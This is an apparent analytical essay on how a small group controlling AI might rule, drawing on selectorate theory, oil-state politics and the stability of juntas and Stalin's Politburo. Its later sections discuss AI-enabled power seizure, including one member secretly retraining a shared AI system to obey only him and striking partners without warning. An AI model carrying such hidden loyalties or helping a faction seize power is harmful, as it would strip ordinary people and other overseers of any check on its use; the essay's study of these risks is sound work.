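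The comparison is imperfect, because ministers deserve most of the credit for Belgium's laws, and racism made it easier for Leopold and his agents to brutalise the Congolese. But he was the same man in both places, so a change in his character can't explain the difference. Leopold needed the Congolese to work, which should have protected them if Olson is right, but he expected plantations elsewhere to bring down the price of wild rubber, so he had a reason to take as much as possible quickly.

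Selectorate theory also shows a problem with treating everyone except the ruler as a single group, as the simple model does. A ruler with a d of 0.30 who depends on ten generals could give them the whole 30%. The rest of the population benefits from his dependence only if he needs so many supporters that public goods are the cheapest way to please them.

### Does the size of the coalition matter?

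Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors tested their theory on many outcomes, from economic growth to measles vaccination, and it seemed to do very well. For example, they estimated that people live nearly 13.5 years longer in countries with the largest coalitions than in countries with the smallest.

Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious mistake in these tests. Countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, and democracy might help people in other ways, for example through a free press. To separate the effect of coalition size from democracy's other effects, the book first used W and S to predict how democratic each country was, and then controlled only for the part of democracy that W and S did not predict. But this credits W with everything that W and democracy have in common. Clarke and Stone prove that it produces the same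 estimate for W as not controlling for democracy at all.

When they controlled for democracy itself, 28 of the book's 70 results were no longer statistically significant and another 5 were significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. Its estimate for life expectancy was more than four times too large, and the corrected gap is about three years. Larger coalitions were now associated with lower government spending, although the theory predicts higher. A few results held up or got stronger, including those for the number of doctors and measles vaccination.

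In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of their method but not the critics' conclusion. They ran new tests that control for the elements of democracy other than the size of the winning coalition (W), and they maintain that W predicts how many public goods and private benefits rulers provide.

It is hard to say who is right, because needing many supporters is part of what makes a country a democracy. The book's measure of W is also built from the ratings that researchers use to score democracy, so controlling for the whole score may remove some of W's own effect. Clarke and Stone admit that the theory could be correct and the data too crude to show it. But when they tried a different measure of W/S, only 2 of 29 results supported the theory, while 10 significantly contradicted it.

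The book's measure of W has only five possible values, so it can't distinguish a ruler who needs ten supporters from one who needs ten thousand. Claims about what happens as W approaches zero therefore rest more on the theory's logic than on these tests.

A small group that used AI to take over a democracy would probably no longer face elections or a free press, or need supporters, so the outlook for ordinary people is bad whichever of these had been protecting them. The dispute over which one protects people matters more for choosing safeguards. If people are protected because rulers need many supporters, it would help to require a thousand people to approve certain orders before an AI system could obey them, even if nobody had elected those thousand. If the protection comes from courts and a free press, the thousand might just sell their approval.

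### The personalist penalty

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing autocracies with one another. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025, revised 2026) distinguishes personalist autocracies, where one person or a tiny elite decides, from institutionalised ones, where a party, army or legislature limits the leader. Between 1961 and 2010, growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% in personalist autocracies. An extra percentage point of growth a year for fifty years makes a country 64% richer than it would otherwise have been.

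Strongmen may take over countries that were already doing badly, so these averages don't show that personal rule causes slow growth. Blattman and colleagues therefore looked at how a country's income changed when it moved from one kind of regime to another. They controlled for lasting differences between countries, each country's income over the previous four years, and shocks that hit the whole world.

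The analysis has seven versions, which use six measures of personal rule. In three of the seven, personalist autocracies did significantly worse than institutionalised ones, and a change from democracy to personalist autocracy lowered income by about 1% in the first year. The other four showed no reliable difference. Institutionalised autocracies were statistically indistinguishable from democracies in all seven.

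Two of the three positive results use the same measure of personal rule, so only two of the six measures show a penalty. But a null result on one measure is only weak evidence against a penalty on another, because the six measures barely agree on which regimes are personalist. Most of the correlations between them are around 0.2, and Mao's China counts as personalist on some and institutionalised on others. The measure behind two of the positive results tracks how many offices the leader holds, whether his relatives hold office and how free he is from the party and the army. A small group in control of AI would look fairly similar to a regime that scores high on this measure.

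How much power a ruler holds personally is separate from how harsh the regime is. The Soviet Union after Stalin was a harsh dictatorship with strong institutions, while Venezuela under Hugo Chávez still had some features of a democracy even as he concentrated power in his own hands. When Blattman and colleagues separated the two, they found that slower economic growth was associated with personal rule but not with harshness.

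The penalty seems to have different causes on the two measures that show it. On the measure based on offices and relatives, private investment is about 4% lower in personalist than in institutionalised autocracies, and riots are more common. This fits Olson's argument that an autocrat can't make a fully believable promise not to seize a factory, because no judge can hold him to it. Gehlbach similarly says in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2025) that growth depends most on whether a government can make credible commitments.

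The other measure counts the branches of government that can block a change in policy. When that measure is used, personalist autocracies have fewer children in school, higher child mortality and more civil war. Selectorate theory predicts the results for schooling and child mortality, which are better evidence of how rulers treat people than growth is. But neither explanation is well established. Nyrup found little link between constraints on an autocrat and investment, and personalist rulers may do worse simply because their ministers are afraid to tell them bad news.

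### When a ruler needs nobody

Even the most personalist rulers in these data needed soldiers and officials. If AI replaced these people a few at a time, W would fall from thousands to a handful of engineers and finally to zero.

In the waterworks example, people outside the coalition lose their clean water when W falls below 100. Further falls make no difference to them, because the ruler is already paying his supporters in cash. His need to stay in power therefore stops helping the public long before he can do without supporters.

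As the number of supporters a ruler needs (W) shrinks, those who remain do very well for a while, because their total payment depends on W/S and hardly changes when the selectorate (S) is large. If S is 10,000, fifty supporters share about 10 a year, and the last one left gets about 10 alone, because a challenger could offer that person the entire budget. An engineer whom nobody could replace might demand almost everything. The payments stop abruptly, and only when W reaches zero.

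At that point selectorate theory no longer predicts how the ruler will treat anyone. He doesn't have to reward supporters, but he also doesn't have to keep other people weak, which was Mobutu's reason for not building roads.

A ruler who needs no supporters can still have Olson's incentive. McGuire's king, for example, pays for public goods if he lives off taxes. A ruler with a robot army who lived off taxes on human farmers would likewise have a selfish reason to keep them healthy. McGuire also considers a king whose only interests are his people's. In the invented economy, people would keep 200 under the selfish king and 675 under the benevolent one. Both kings are perfectly secure and face the same economy, so the difference comes entirely from what they want.

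The selfish king has less reason to look after people as their work becomes less valuable to him. Suppose machines do most of the work, and the 80 in the formula for people's output falls to 8. The selfish king then spends 1 on public goods instead of 100, and people keep 2 instead of 200. A benevolent king could make up people's loss by sharing what the machines produce.

Olson remarks that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own needs to make guarding them worthwhile. Most people might be in a similar position under a ruler whose machines did everything better. He would gain nothing by exploiting or protecting them. If he wanted their land for power stations, he would have no reason under either theory to leave it to them, and if he hated them, he would no longer lose taxpayers or soldiers by harming them. The prospect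 of that loss was never a reliable protection, since Stalin and Mao both accepted it.

Once a ruler needs neither people's support nor their work, how he treats them depends on his preferences. The personalist penalty can't show how such a ruler would treat people, because nearly all of the rulers it is based on still needed taxpayers, although a few could rely largely on oil revenue.

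## Rulers who do not need their people's work

Governments funded by oil are the closest precedent for a ruler whose machines do all the work. An oilfield can earn billions of dollars a year with a few thousand workers, many of them foreigners. Political scientists call these governments rentier states, because most of their revenue comes from rents (income from owning something valuable) and little comes from taxing their own citizens. Many researchers think oil makes autocracies less likely to become democracies and gives rulers less reason to look after their people, which they call the resource curse.

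### How oil money changes a ruler's incentives

*The Political Resource Curse* (Wiens, Poast and Clark, 2014) describes two ways in which oil can protect an autocrat. The first is by reducing his need for taxes. A ruler who needs tax revenue has to get it from people who can hide their income or move their businesses abroad, so he may have to give them some say over how he spends it. Democratic institutions may have begun partly as such bargains. A ruler with enough oil doesn't need to bargain, and he can keep taxes low, which removes a common reason for demanding a say.

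The second is through spending. Oil money pays for government jobs and subsidies that win people over, and for police and soldiers to control those who are not won over. Mass protests tend to succeed when they draw large crowds, split the elite and persuade soldiers to change sides. *Curving the Resource Curse* (Pinckney, 2020) argues that oil wealth should make all three less likely.

Oil also weakens a ruler's reason to educate people. Suppose schooling a child costs the ruler $10,000 and raises the child's lifetime income by $60,000. If he takes 30% in tax, he gets back $18,000 and gains $8,000. If oil revenue lets him cut the tax to 5%, he gets back only $3,000 and loses $7,000. He may also worry that educated people will organise against him.

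This ruler could have kept the tax at 30% and collected both incomes, because his people's work is still worth something. AI could make their work worth less. If machines did the child's future job better and more cheaply, schooling might raise lifetime income by only $2,000, and no tax rate could recover the cost of the schooling.

### Do autocracies with oil last longer?

The political scientist Michael Ross argued in 2001 that oil hinders democracy, and many later studies supported his claim. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected that these studies mostly compared different countries over fairly short periods. Such comparisons can mislead because a country like Saudi Arabia might be an autocracy for reasons unrelated to oil. Haber and Menaldo assembled data going back to 1800 and looked at whether each country became less democratic as its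 resource income rose. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight became less democratic as this income rose, while 19 became more democratic.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They note that no country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until governments took control of the industry in the 1970s. By one estimate they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil protects autocrats by giving them money, the effect should appear only after these takeovers, which is what they found.

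| Period | Yearly chance of becoming a democracy: major oil producers | Yearly chance of becoming a democracy: other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.90% | 1.66% |
| 1981–2002 | 0.74% | 3.51% |

Major oil producers here are countries with more than $500 of oil income per person. At the later rates, about one in seven autocracies among them would become democracies within twenty years, compared with about half of other autocracies.

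Andersen and Ross also explain why so many of the 53 countries seemed unharmed. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more, so the oil states' gains do not show that oil was harmless.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that oil has no effect, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Andersen and Ross estimate that when oil income rises by about $2,600 per person, a country's score on a 100-point scale of democracy falls over five years by 1 point if the effect began in 1980, or by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. They admit that they can't prove that government control of the profits caused the change. The years after 1980 included the end of the Cold War, which brought down many autocracies in places with little oil.

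Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013), in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, find that oil helps an autocratic regime survive by making it less likely to lose power to another group of autocrats. They find that oil doesn't make democracy less likely. They also find that dictatorships with more oil income spend more on their armies, which may deter coups. If they are right, oil makes regimes more stable without much reducing people's chance of democracy, since the alternative was often another dictator.

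Oil seems less dangerous where democracy came first. Wiens and colleagues studied 166 countries between 1816 and 2006. In an autocracy about as dependent on natural resources as Egypt, doubling that dependence lowered its chance of being a democracy a year later by about a quarter, for example from 5% to 3.8%. They found no appreciable effect in democracies. But every country in their most dependent group, where resources averaged at least a quarter of the economy, was an autocracy. Norway, where resources averaged between 3% and 8%, was in the low-dependence group. So we don't know whether a democracy would survive if nearly all of its income came from something other than its citizens' work.

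### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea all have a lot of oil for their size, but life in them is very different. UNDP's *Human Development Index and Its Components* (2025) puts income per person in Equatorial Guinea at $12,762. Freedom House, an American organisation, rates political rights and civil liberties out of 100. Its *Freedom in the World 2024* (2024) gave Equatorial Guinea 5 points, none of them for political rights. In 2026, Freedom House gave Norway 99. The incomes for Norway and Oman below are approximate.

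| | Norway | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person, 2023 | over $100,000 | $35,000–40,000 | $12,762 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 3 | 9 | 109 |
| Freedom House score | 99 | about 24 | 5 |

The amount of oil per person doesn't explain the gap between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, according to *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023). Both were very poor in the 1970s, when the men who would rule them for decades took power. Oil per person matters more in a country like Nigeria, which pumps more oil than Oman but has over 200 million people. Even a benevolent Nigerian government would have only a few hundred dollars of oil money a year to spend per person.

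Institutions explain much more about Norway. It had been a stable democracy with a competent civil service for decades when companies struck oil there in 1969, so voters and parliament could decide what to do with the money. Oman had almost no institutions in 1970, yet its child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. A country evidently doesn't need democracy to spend oil money on clinics, though Omanis still can't vote out their ruler.

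Sultan Said bin Taimur, who ruled Oman until he was replaced in 1970, had oil money from the mid-1960s but shared very little of it. In 1968 he allotted 75% of his budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. Left-wing rebels were gaining ground, partly because Omanis could see how much better people lived in neighbouring oil states. When British diplomats urged Said to build schools, he replied, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." He thought schools would create more rebels.

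In July 1970 his son Qaboos overthrew him with British support. The number of pupils in Oman rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Father and son had faced the same rebels and had the same oil, so the ruler clearly made a difference.

This doesn't show that Qaboos was kinder. British records describe him as angry that his father had not used the new wealth for the people, but also as convinced that rapid development would keep the country stable. He also kept increasing military spending. Oil revenue was growing fast, so he could afford both schools and the military.

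Eibl and Hertog think that threats like this one explain why some oil states are generous. They compared each oil state where a mass movement had tried to take over the central government with a weighted mix of other countries that had been on a similar path beforehand. Over the next fifteen years, secondary school enrolment in the oil states was 15 percentage points higher than in the comparison group, and access to good healthcare and basic education was more equal. Similar movements brought no consistent improvement in countries without much oil, whose rulers had less money to buy people off. Separatist movements brought none either, perhaps because better services don't satisfy people who want their own state.

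The enrolment result comes from only nine oil states, and the benefits appeared only where the movement was left-wing. Rulers also increased repression while providing these benefits. Still, the finding fits Oman well. Qaboos hardly needed the work of people who might join a rebellion, but he did need them not to join, and that need is his dependence (d) in the simple model of a ruler's generosity.

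This weakens the hope that a small group with aligned AI would treat people as the Gulf monarchies treat their citizens. If the group had nothing to fear from a rebellion, it would lack Qaboos's reason for providing public services. However, Oman's services kept improving long after he defeated the rebels in the mid-1970s. He may have cared about his people, or he may have expected trouble if he took away services they had come to rely on. If AI could stop any uprising, only the first motive would remain.

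The average effect of oil on people's health and education is less clear than the phrase "resource curse" suggests. Most studies find that oil does harm, but Eibl and Hertog point out that these studies usually compare oil states with equally rich countries that have no oil. This leaves out the benefit of oil income, since a country like Oman would have been much poorer without its oil. The few studies that avoid this mistake find that natural resources improve people's lives on average.

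### Whom Gulf generosity leaves out

Gulf governments are generous mainly to citizens. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, many of them construction workers, cleaners and maids from South Asia and Africa. Under the kafala system, a migrant's right to stay depends on their employer. Some Gulf states have loosened the rules, but a worker who complains about unpaid wages can still lose their job and visa.

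Gulf rulers look after their citizens better than their migrant workers, even though the Gulf economies would stop without migrants and many citizens hold government jobs that produce little. Rulers' need for people's work protects those people only if they can withhold it. Migrants have little power to do so, because an employer can replace any one of them with another and the government can deport those who organise.

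Citizenship isn't a secure protection either, because the ruler can decide who has it. Kuwait's government has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people since 2024, when the emir suspended the elected parliament. A small group in control of AI could likewise be very generous to "its people" and still decide who counts as one of them.

### The argument that AI would do the same to everyone

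Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could put almost every government in the position of an oil state. They think states and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in money through their work and taxes, and because they can vote or rebel. If AI does all the work, the first reason disappears. Governments would live off taxes on a few AI companies and would have no financial reason to pay for schools or support the unemployed. People without an income would then find it harder to defend their remaining political power.

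They expect this curse to be stronger than the original one, because AI can replace not only taxpayers, as oil can, but also the people who run the oilfields, the ministries and the army. They don't think Oman offers a solution, because a ruler can withdraw welfare once the danger has passed, and AI surveillance and cheap drones would make rebellion much harder. They put more hope in strong democratic institutions and in an economy that still needs people.

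*The Intelligence Curse* contrasts Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has enormous mineral wealth and terrible poverty. This comparison is weak. One commenter on the paper objects that the two countries differ in too many other ways. Much of Congo's wealth is still in the ground, where it gives a ruler no income, and the country has been through devastating wars. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a fairer comparison, and they show that rulers with similar incentives can treat their people very differently.

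A more basic objection is that many people might own the machines. Someone with enough shares in AI companies would not need a wage, much as Norwegians benefit from their national oil fund, which is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But ownership is currently very unequal, and in the United States the richest tenth of households hold nearly nine tenths of the shares. Shareholders also rely on courts to enforce their rights, so wide ownership would do little against a group that could override the courts.

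Governments could also tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Drago and Laine reply that a state that did this might fall behind its rivals. That could be a serious obstacle during a race, but not for a group that had already overcome all its rivals. Wiens and colleagues' account of taxation also implies that a government that got most of its revenue from, say, three companies would have to bargain with them, and they could end up with the influence that taxpayers have today.

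Perhaps the best objection is that voters may act first, using their votes, jobs and unions to set up a public fund or a tax while they still have the power to insist on it. This would be like a country having institutions before it finds oil. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also worries that AI could concentrate the economy and break democratic institutions, but treats this as a tail risk, unlikely but very bad. Drago and Laine treat something similar as the default outcome.

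These objections are mostly reasons to doubt that a small group would get control. A group that did get control could cancel the shares, keep the taxes and ignore the vote.

A change in where governments get their money would be one sign that the argument is coming true. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of revenue in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine compare this with oil's share of government revenue, about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Job losses alone would be weaker evidence, because a country can have high unemployment while its government still depends on everyone else's taxes.

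### Where oil is a poor guide

Rulers who live off oil revenue still depend on some people. In late 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike against the shah, and production fell from about six million barrels a day to a small fraction of that. He fled the country within months. The shah had needed tens of thousands of workers to produce the oil and soldiers willing to defend him, but a ruler with aligned AI might not need either.

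Rulers who live off oil also need foreign customers. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, other countries stopped buying Iraqi oil, which cut off most of Saddam Hussein's income. The embargo didn't make him treat Iraqis better, and ordinary people suffered far more than he did. But customers can sometimes set conditions for buying. A group whose machines produced everything it wanted would not need customers, so it could not be pressured in this way.

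Some differences make AI look less dangerous than oil. Many countries found oil when they were poor, newly independent or already autocratic, whereas many of the leading AI companies are in the United States, a long-standing democracy. Income from AI might also be steadier. Oil income rises and falls with the world price, so a government can promise its people more than it can later afford.

But the ruler of an oil state knows that the oil, or the demand for it, will eventually run out. Saudi Arabia has been trying to prepare for this since 2016 by building up other industries. Over the same period it has let women drive and made it easier for them to take jobs, and the share of Saudi women in the workforce has roughly doubled. The government had several motives, but an economy without oil will need those women's work. AI won't run out, so its owners would never have to plan for a time when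 they needed people again.

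## Whether the members of a small group would stay together

A ruler who no longer needed workers or customers might still need his colleagues, and colleagues have removed more autocrats than any other group. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 autocrats who lost power by unconstitutional means since the Second World War. Coups removed 205 of them (68%), popular uprisings 32, and foreign intervention 16 (cited in Egorov and Sonin, 2026, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*).

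The 303 exclude anyone who died of natural causes or left at the end of a fixed term, so the count doesn't show that most ruling groups fall apart. But *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) reports that about two thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and about a third involved open violence.

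A group can survive the removal of its leader. Argentina's military junta replaced its president, Roberto Viola, in December 1981 after less than nine months, and the armed forces went on ruling until 1983. One member can also come to dominate the group. Four commanders took power together in Chile in 1973 and talked of rotating the presidency. Augusto Pinochet, who led the army, became president the next year and kept the job until 1990. In 1978 he dismissed the air force commander, who had opposed him.

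### How a leader outgrows his allies

Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, explains how shared rule can turn into one-man rule. A dictator can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense, and they can deter him only by threatening a coup. But a coup may fail, and the allies see only part of what he does, so they can't always tell whether he is trying to gain power. If he puts a friend in charge of the capital's garrison, for example, he may be strengthening his own position, or the friend may be the best officer available.

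An invented example shows why small steps work. Each ally's place in the regime is worth 60 to him. A coup has an 80% chance of success. Success would leave him with 60 and failure with nothing, so a coup is worth 48. If the leader suddenly cut the value of each place to 40, his allies would rebel. Suppose instead that he cuts it by 5 at a time, and that each cut lowers a coup's chance of success by 10 percentage points. After four cuts, a place is worth 40 and a coup only 24, so the allies don't rebel. After eight, a coup has no chance of success, and he can take the remaining 20 whenever he likes.

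Allies who could foresee all eight steps would have good reason to rebel at the start. In Svolik's model they can't be sure whether the leader is grabbing power, so they sometimes miss a real grab and sometimes overthrow a leader who was keeping the bargain. Each would also rather let somebody else take the risk of acting first.

Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, work out when the threat of rebellion disappears. A ruler controls a share λ of all the power in a country and needs a share κ to govern, so he recruits allies who hold the difference, κ − λ. Rebels would need κ too. Everyone outside the ruling coalition can supply 1 − κ of it, and the rest has to come from the ruler's own allies. The fraction of his allies who must change sides is therefore

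(2κ − 1) ÷ (κ − λ)

If governing takes 60% of the power and the ruler holds 10% himself, a rebellion needs 40% of his allies. If he holds 30%, it needs two thirds of them, and if he holds 40%, it needs all of them. If he holds more than 40%, a rebellion would fail even if all his allies joined it.

Allies also have to work out whether the ruler is cheating them. When he says there is no money to share this year, he may be telling the truth. If they can't check, they have to threaten to rebel in every bad year, and the regime may collapse even when nobody has cheated. Boix and Svolik argue that councils and parties help by letting allies see the accounts.

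In their model the ruler keeps the bargain only if he cares enough about the future. Let b be the share promised to the allies, π the chance of a good year and φ the chance that a rebellion would succeed. The value he puts on next year, relative to this one, must be at least

b ÷ [b + πφ(1 − b)] if the allies can see the accounts

b ÷ [b + φ(π − b)] if they can't

The table gives the results when the allies are due half of the income and four years in five are good.

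| Chance that a rebellion succeeds (φ) | Required value of next year, open accounts | Required value of next year, secret accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |

Open accounts help a little when the allies are strong and hardly at all when they are weak. The model assumes that every ruler values next year less than this year (a value below 1), so nobody keeps the bargain in the case shown in the bottom row.

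Boix and Svolik find in data on dictatorships that leaders with such institutions last longer and are less vulnerable to economic downturns. They also find that the end of the Cold War and dependence on a few exports, two rough signs of a change in the balance of power, predict whether dictatorships have legislatures. Neither sign measures what a ruler's allies could do to him, so the historical cases are probably more informative.

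### Stalin's colleagues, before and after

Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922, a post that let him place his supporters throughout the party. Lenin, who was dying, dictated a note recommending that the party remove Stalin from the post. But when party leaders discussed the note in 1924, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev helped Stalin keep the job, because they were more afraid of Leon Trotsky, who ran the army.

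Trotsky lost control of the army in January 1925. By the end of that year Stalin had new allies, including Nikolai Bukharin, and they helped him defeat Zinoviev and Kamenev. Those two then joined forces with Trotsky, but the party expelled all three in late 1927. In 1928 Stalin turned on Bukharin. Bukharin secretly visited Kamenev and warned him that Stalin would destroy them all, but Kamenev no longer had any power to help him.

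In mid-1924 the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, had seven full members. By the end of 1940 Stalin was the only one alive. He had four of the others shot, a fifth killed himself when he faced arrest, and a Soviet agent murdered Trotsky in Mexico.

This fits the idea of small steps, but secrecy was only part of the problem. Zinoviev and Kamenev had read Lenin's warning about Stalin and could have stopped him in 1924 at little risk to themselves, but they kept him because he was useful against Trotsky. Bukharin made much the same mistake a year later.

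According to Boix and Svolik, the Politburo's formal rules hardly changed after the purges of 1936 to 1938, but Stalin now made the important decisions with four to eight people he chose, often late at night and without any record. When he was ill and often away from Moscow between 1950 and 1952, the others began to meet without him about forty times a year, with a fixed membership and agenda. So the men who had obeyed his whims went back to following rules as soon as the balance of power allowed it.

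Those rules became the basis of a collective leadership that lasted for decades after his death, though its membership changed. In 1957 most of Nikita Khrushchev's senior colleagues tried to remove him and failed. He sent one of them, Vyacheslav Molotov, to be ambassador to Mongolia and another, Georgy Malenkov, to run a power station. In 1964 his colleagues removed him, and he lived on a pension until he died in 1971.

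Milder penalties for losing a power struggle probably helped the arrangement last. Under Stalin, a member who feared losing had a strong reason to destroy his rivals first, but after 1953 losing usually meant a worse job. In Boix and Svolik's model, a lighter punishment for failed rebels also makes rebellion more likely to succeed, which deters the leader from breaking the agreement to share power.

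Mexico had more than fifty presidents in its first four decades of independence, or about one every nine months, but it later found another solution. Under its ruling party, each president served a single six-year term and handed over power before he could come to dominate everyone else. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that a dictator's promises to share power are believable if a party really controls who gets which post and everyone expects the party to last. A group that had just seized power with AI would have no such party, and its members might not expect to need one.

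The months after a takeover may be especially dangerous for the leader's partners. Sudduth argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that dictators purge their rivals when the risk of a coup is temporarily low, and that the risk is low after a successful coup because other members of the elite are then less able to organise another. Clague and colleagues find that coup attempts are most common in an autocrat's first year, which seems to conflict with this argument, although some of those attempts may be responses to a purge.

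Timoneda and his co-authors use the case of Libya to argue that a failed coup can also speed up the move to one-man rule. Muammar Gaddafi began in 1969 as chairman of a council of twelve officers. After some members plotted against him in 1975, only five were left, and he abolished the council in 1977.

### Coalitions that nobody dares to break

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin showed in 2008 that a group can hold together even if its members have no institutions and can't trust one another's promises. In their model, as Gehlbach and colleagues explain it, any part of a ruling group can eliminate the rest if it has more power than they do. The survivors divide everything in proportion to their power, but they can't make a believable promise not to eliminate more members later.

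A group of two is therefore unsafe, because the stronger member removes the weaker. In a group of three with powers of 3, 4 and 5, no member can beat the other two combined. The members with powers of 3 and 4 could together remove the third, but the member with 4 would then remove the member with 3. The weaker partner in any pair can foresee being removed next and refuses to take part, so the three stay together.

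If the group had a fourth member with a power of 10, he would be stronger than any two of the others combined, so nobody could safely join him in a smaller group. But the other three have a combined power of 12 and know that they would be safe with one another afterwards, so they would remove him even though he is the strongest.

Acemoglu and his co-authors compare this to the fall of Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's former secret police chief, whom his colleagues arrested less than four months after Stalin died. If Stalin had a power of 20 and the other four had a combined power of 22, the group of five would have been stable while he lived. The four could have removed him only with Beria's help, and Beria would have refused because he would have been removed next. But nobody measured these powers, and different numbers could have explained a different outcome.

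When members have nearly equal power, the stable group sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each one more than double the last. A group of five is unstable because three members can remove the other two and then be safe. In a group of seven, it takes four to remove three, but four would then shrink to three, and whoever expects to lose that second round won't join the first. (If powers are exactly equal, two members can't remove each other, and the stable sizes become 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.)

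A stable group can therefore become unstable when it loses a member. If one of seven near-equals dies, three of the remaining six purge the other three. If one of three dies, the stronger survivor takes full control. A change in members' relative power can also destabilize the group. If the member with power 5 gained better AI and rose to 8, he could remove the members with 3 and 4 at once. Armies usually grow slowly enough for others to respond, but one member's AI systems might improve a great deal in a few weeks.

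A slide into one-man rule is common but not inevitable. Real groups don't follow the model's exact rules. The model assumes that everyone knows how strong everyone else is and that those who carry out a purge lose nothing by it, and people who have worked together for twenty years may feel some loyalty. Egorov and Sonin also cite work by Newson and Trebbi, who think the term "winner-take-all" is misleading for many autocracies, where several factions balance one another because none can defeat the rest.

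### What a split would mean for everyone else

Sharing decisions makes extreme rule less likely only while the group stays together. Suppose that 5% of the people who might join such a group are malevolent and that five of them take power. If they decide by majority, the malevolent members get their way only if there are at least three of them, and the chance of that is

10(0.05³)(0.95²) + 5(0.05⁴)(0.95) + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.1%

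If the five fight until one is left, and the worst of them always wins, the winner will be malevolent whenever the group contains at least one malevolent person. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, compared with 5% for a single ruler picked at random from the same pool. Sharing power therefore makes malevolent rule more than four times as likely in this case, although it makes it far less likely if the group holds together.

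The 23% is close to a worst case, because ruthless people don't always win. Stalin did, but Beria lost, partly because his colleagues feared him. If a malevolent member were three times as likely to win as each of the others, the risk would be about 10%.

These figures also assume that the members' characters are independent, which is unlikely if they chose one another. Suppose one group in ten forms around a callous founder and draws its members from a pool in which 40% are malevolent, while the other groups draw from a much better pool. If 5% of members overall are still malevolent, the risks change as follows.

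| | Characters independent | Characters related |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five malevolent | 0.1% | 3% |
| At least one of five malevolent | 23% | 14% |

If members choose their friends to join them, majority rule is a much weaker safeguard. But the risk from a struggle among the members is also lower, because malevolent people are concentrated in fewer groups.

Rivalry among leaders has sometimes helped ordinary people. In 1953, while Stalin's heirs were still competing, Malenkov cut taxes on peasants' private plots and the state paid farms more for their produce. The heirs had good economic reasons for these changes, but they also wanted to be popular. Members of a group whose power came from machines would have less reason to compete for public support, since the public couldn't help them win.

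### Who can command or retrain the AI

Each commander in a junta has his own troops, but people who share one AI system might have no forces of their own, so their safety would depend on whose orders the system obeyed and who could retrain it. For example, three people might agree that the system will act against one of them only if the other two approve. If one of them runs the team that trains the next version, he could make it obey him alone. This would be the secret loyalty that Forethought describes, used against his own partners. He would go from a third of the power to nearly all of it, with no intermediate stage in which the other two could still rebel.

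Myerson (2008), in *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that someone who wants to seize power has to promise rewards to his supporters, but may be better off keeping the rewards once he has won. If nobody could ever remove him, his supporters should not believe him. He therefore gains by creating a council whose members would all turn on him if he cheated any one of them. Boix and Svolik doubt that such shared expectations decide whether a rebellion happens, given how much each rebel risks. They think it depends more on who has the power to win.

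AI makes this disagreement more important. A chief executive planning a takeover might need the help of a few engineers and officials, which would give him a reason to accept a council like Myerson's. Once the AI was in control, he would no longer need them. If Boix and Svolik are right, the council would then constrain him no more than the Politburo's rules constrained Stalin in 1940.

But aligned AI might also enforce a bargain among the members. Boix and Svolik's argument starts from the fact that no independent authority can enforce a bargain among the people who run a dictatorship. Members of a small group could jointly instruct their AI to be that authority. In a group of five, for example, the AI might act on major orders only if three members approved, show all five the same records, and refuse to be retrained unless all five agreed. The bargain would then hold even if no human rebellion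 could succeed.

Each member would first have to be sure that the system worked this way. The person best able to check would often be the one who had trained it, and who could therefore most easily cheat. The others could bring in their own experts, but they would have to trust those experts too. Whoever physically controlled the data centres could perhaps also switch off the shared system and start another.

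The members would also need a rule for expelling one another. If three of the five could expel a member, the agreement would allow the purge that Acemoglu and his co-authors predict. If all five had to agree, no member would have to fear a purge, but the group could never remove anyone who turned out to be cruel. Requiring four votes would be a compromise, though two cruel members could then protect each other.

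### Striking without warning

Human plotters have to recruit other people, and any of them may talk. If a coup needs ten officers and each has a 10% chance of informing on the others, it has only about a 35% chance of staying secret. A member whose AI systems are loyal to him might need no accomplices. His partners' systems would watch for an attack, but they might have only seconds to respond.

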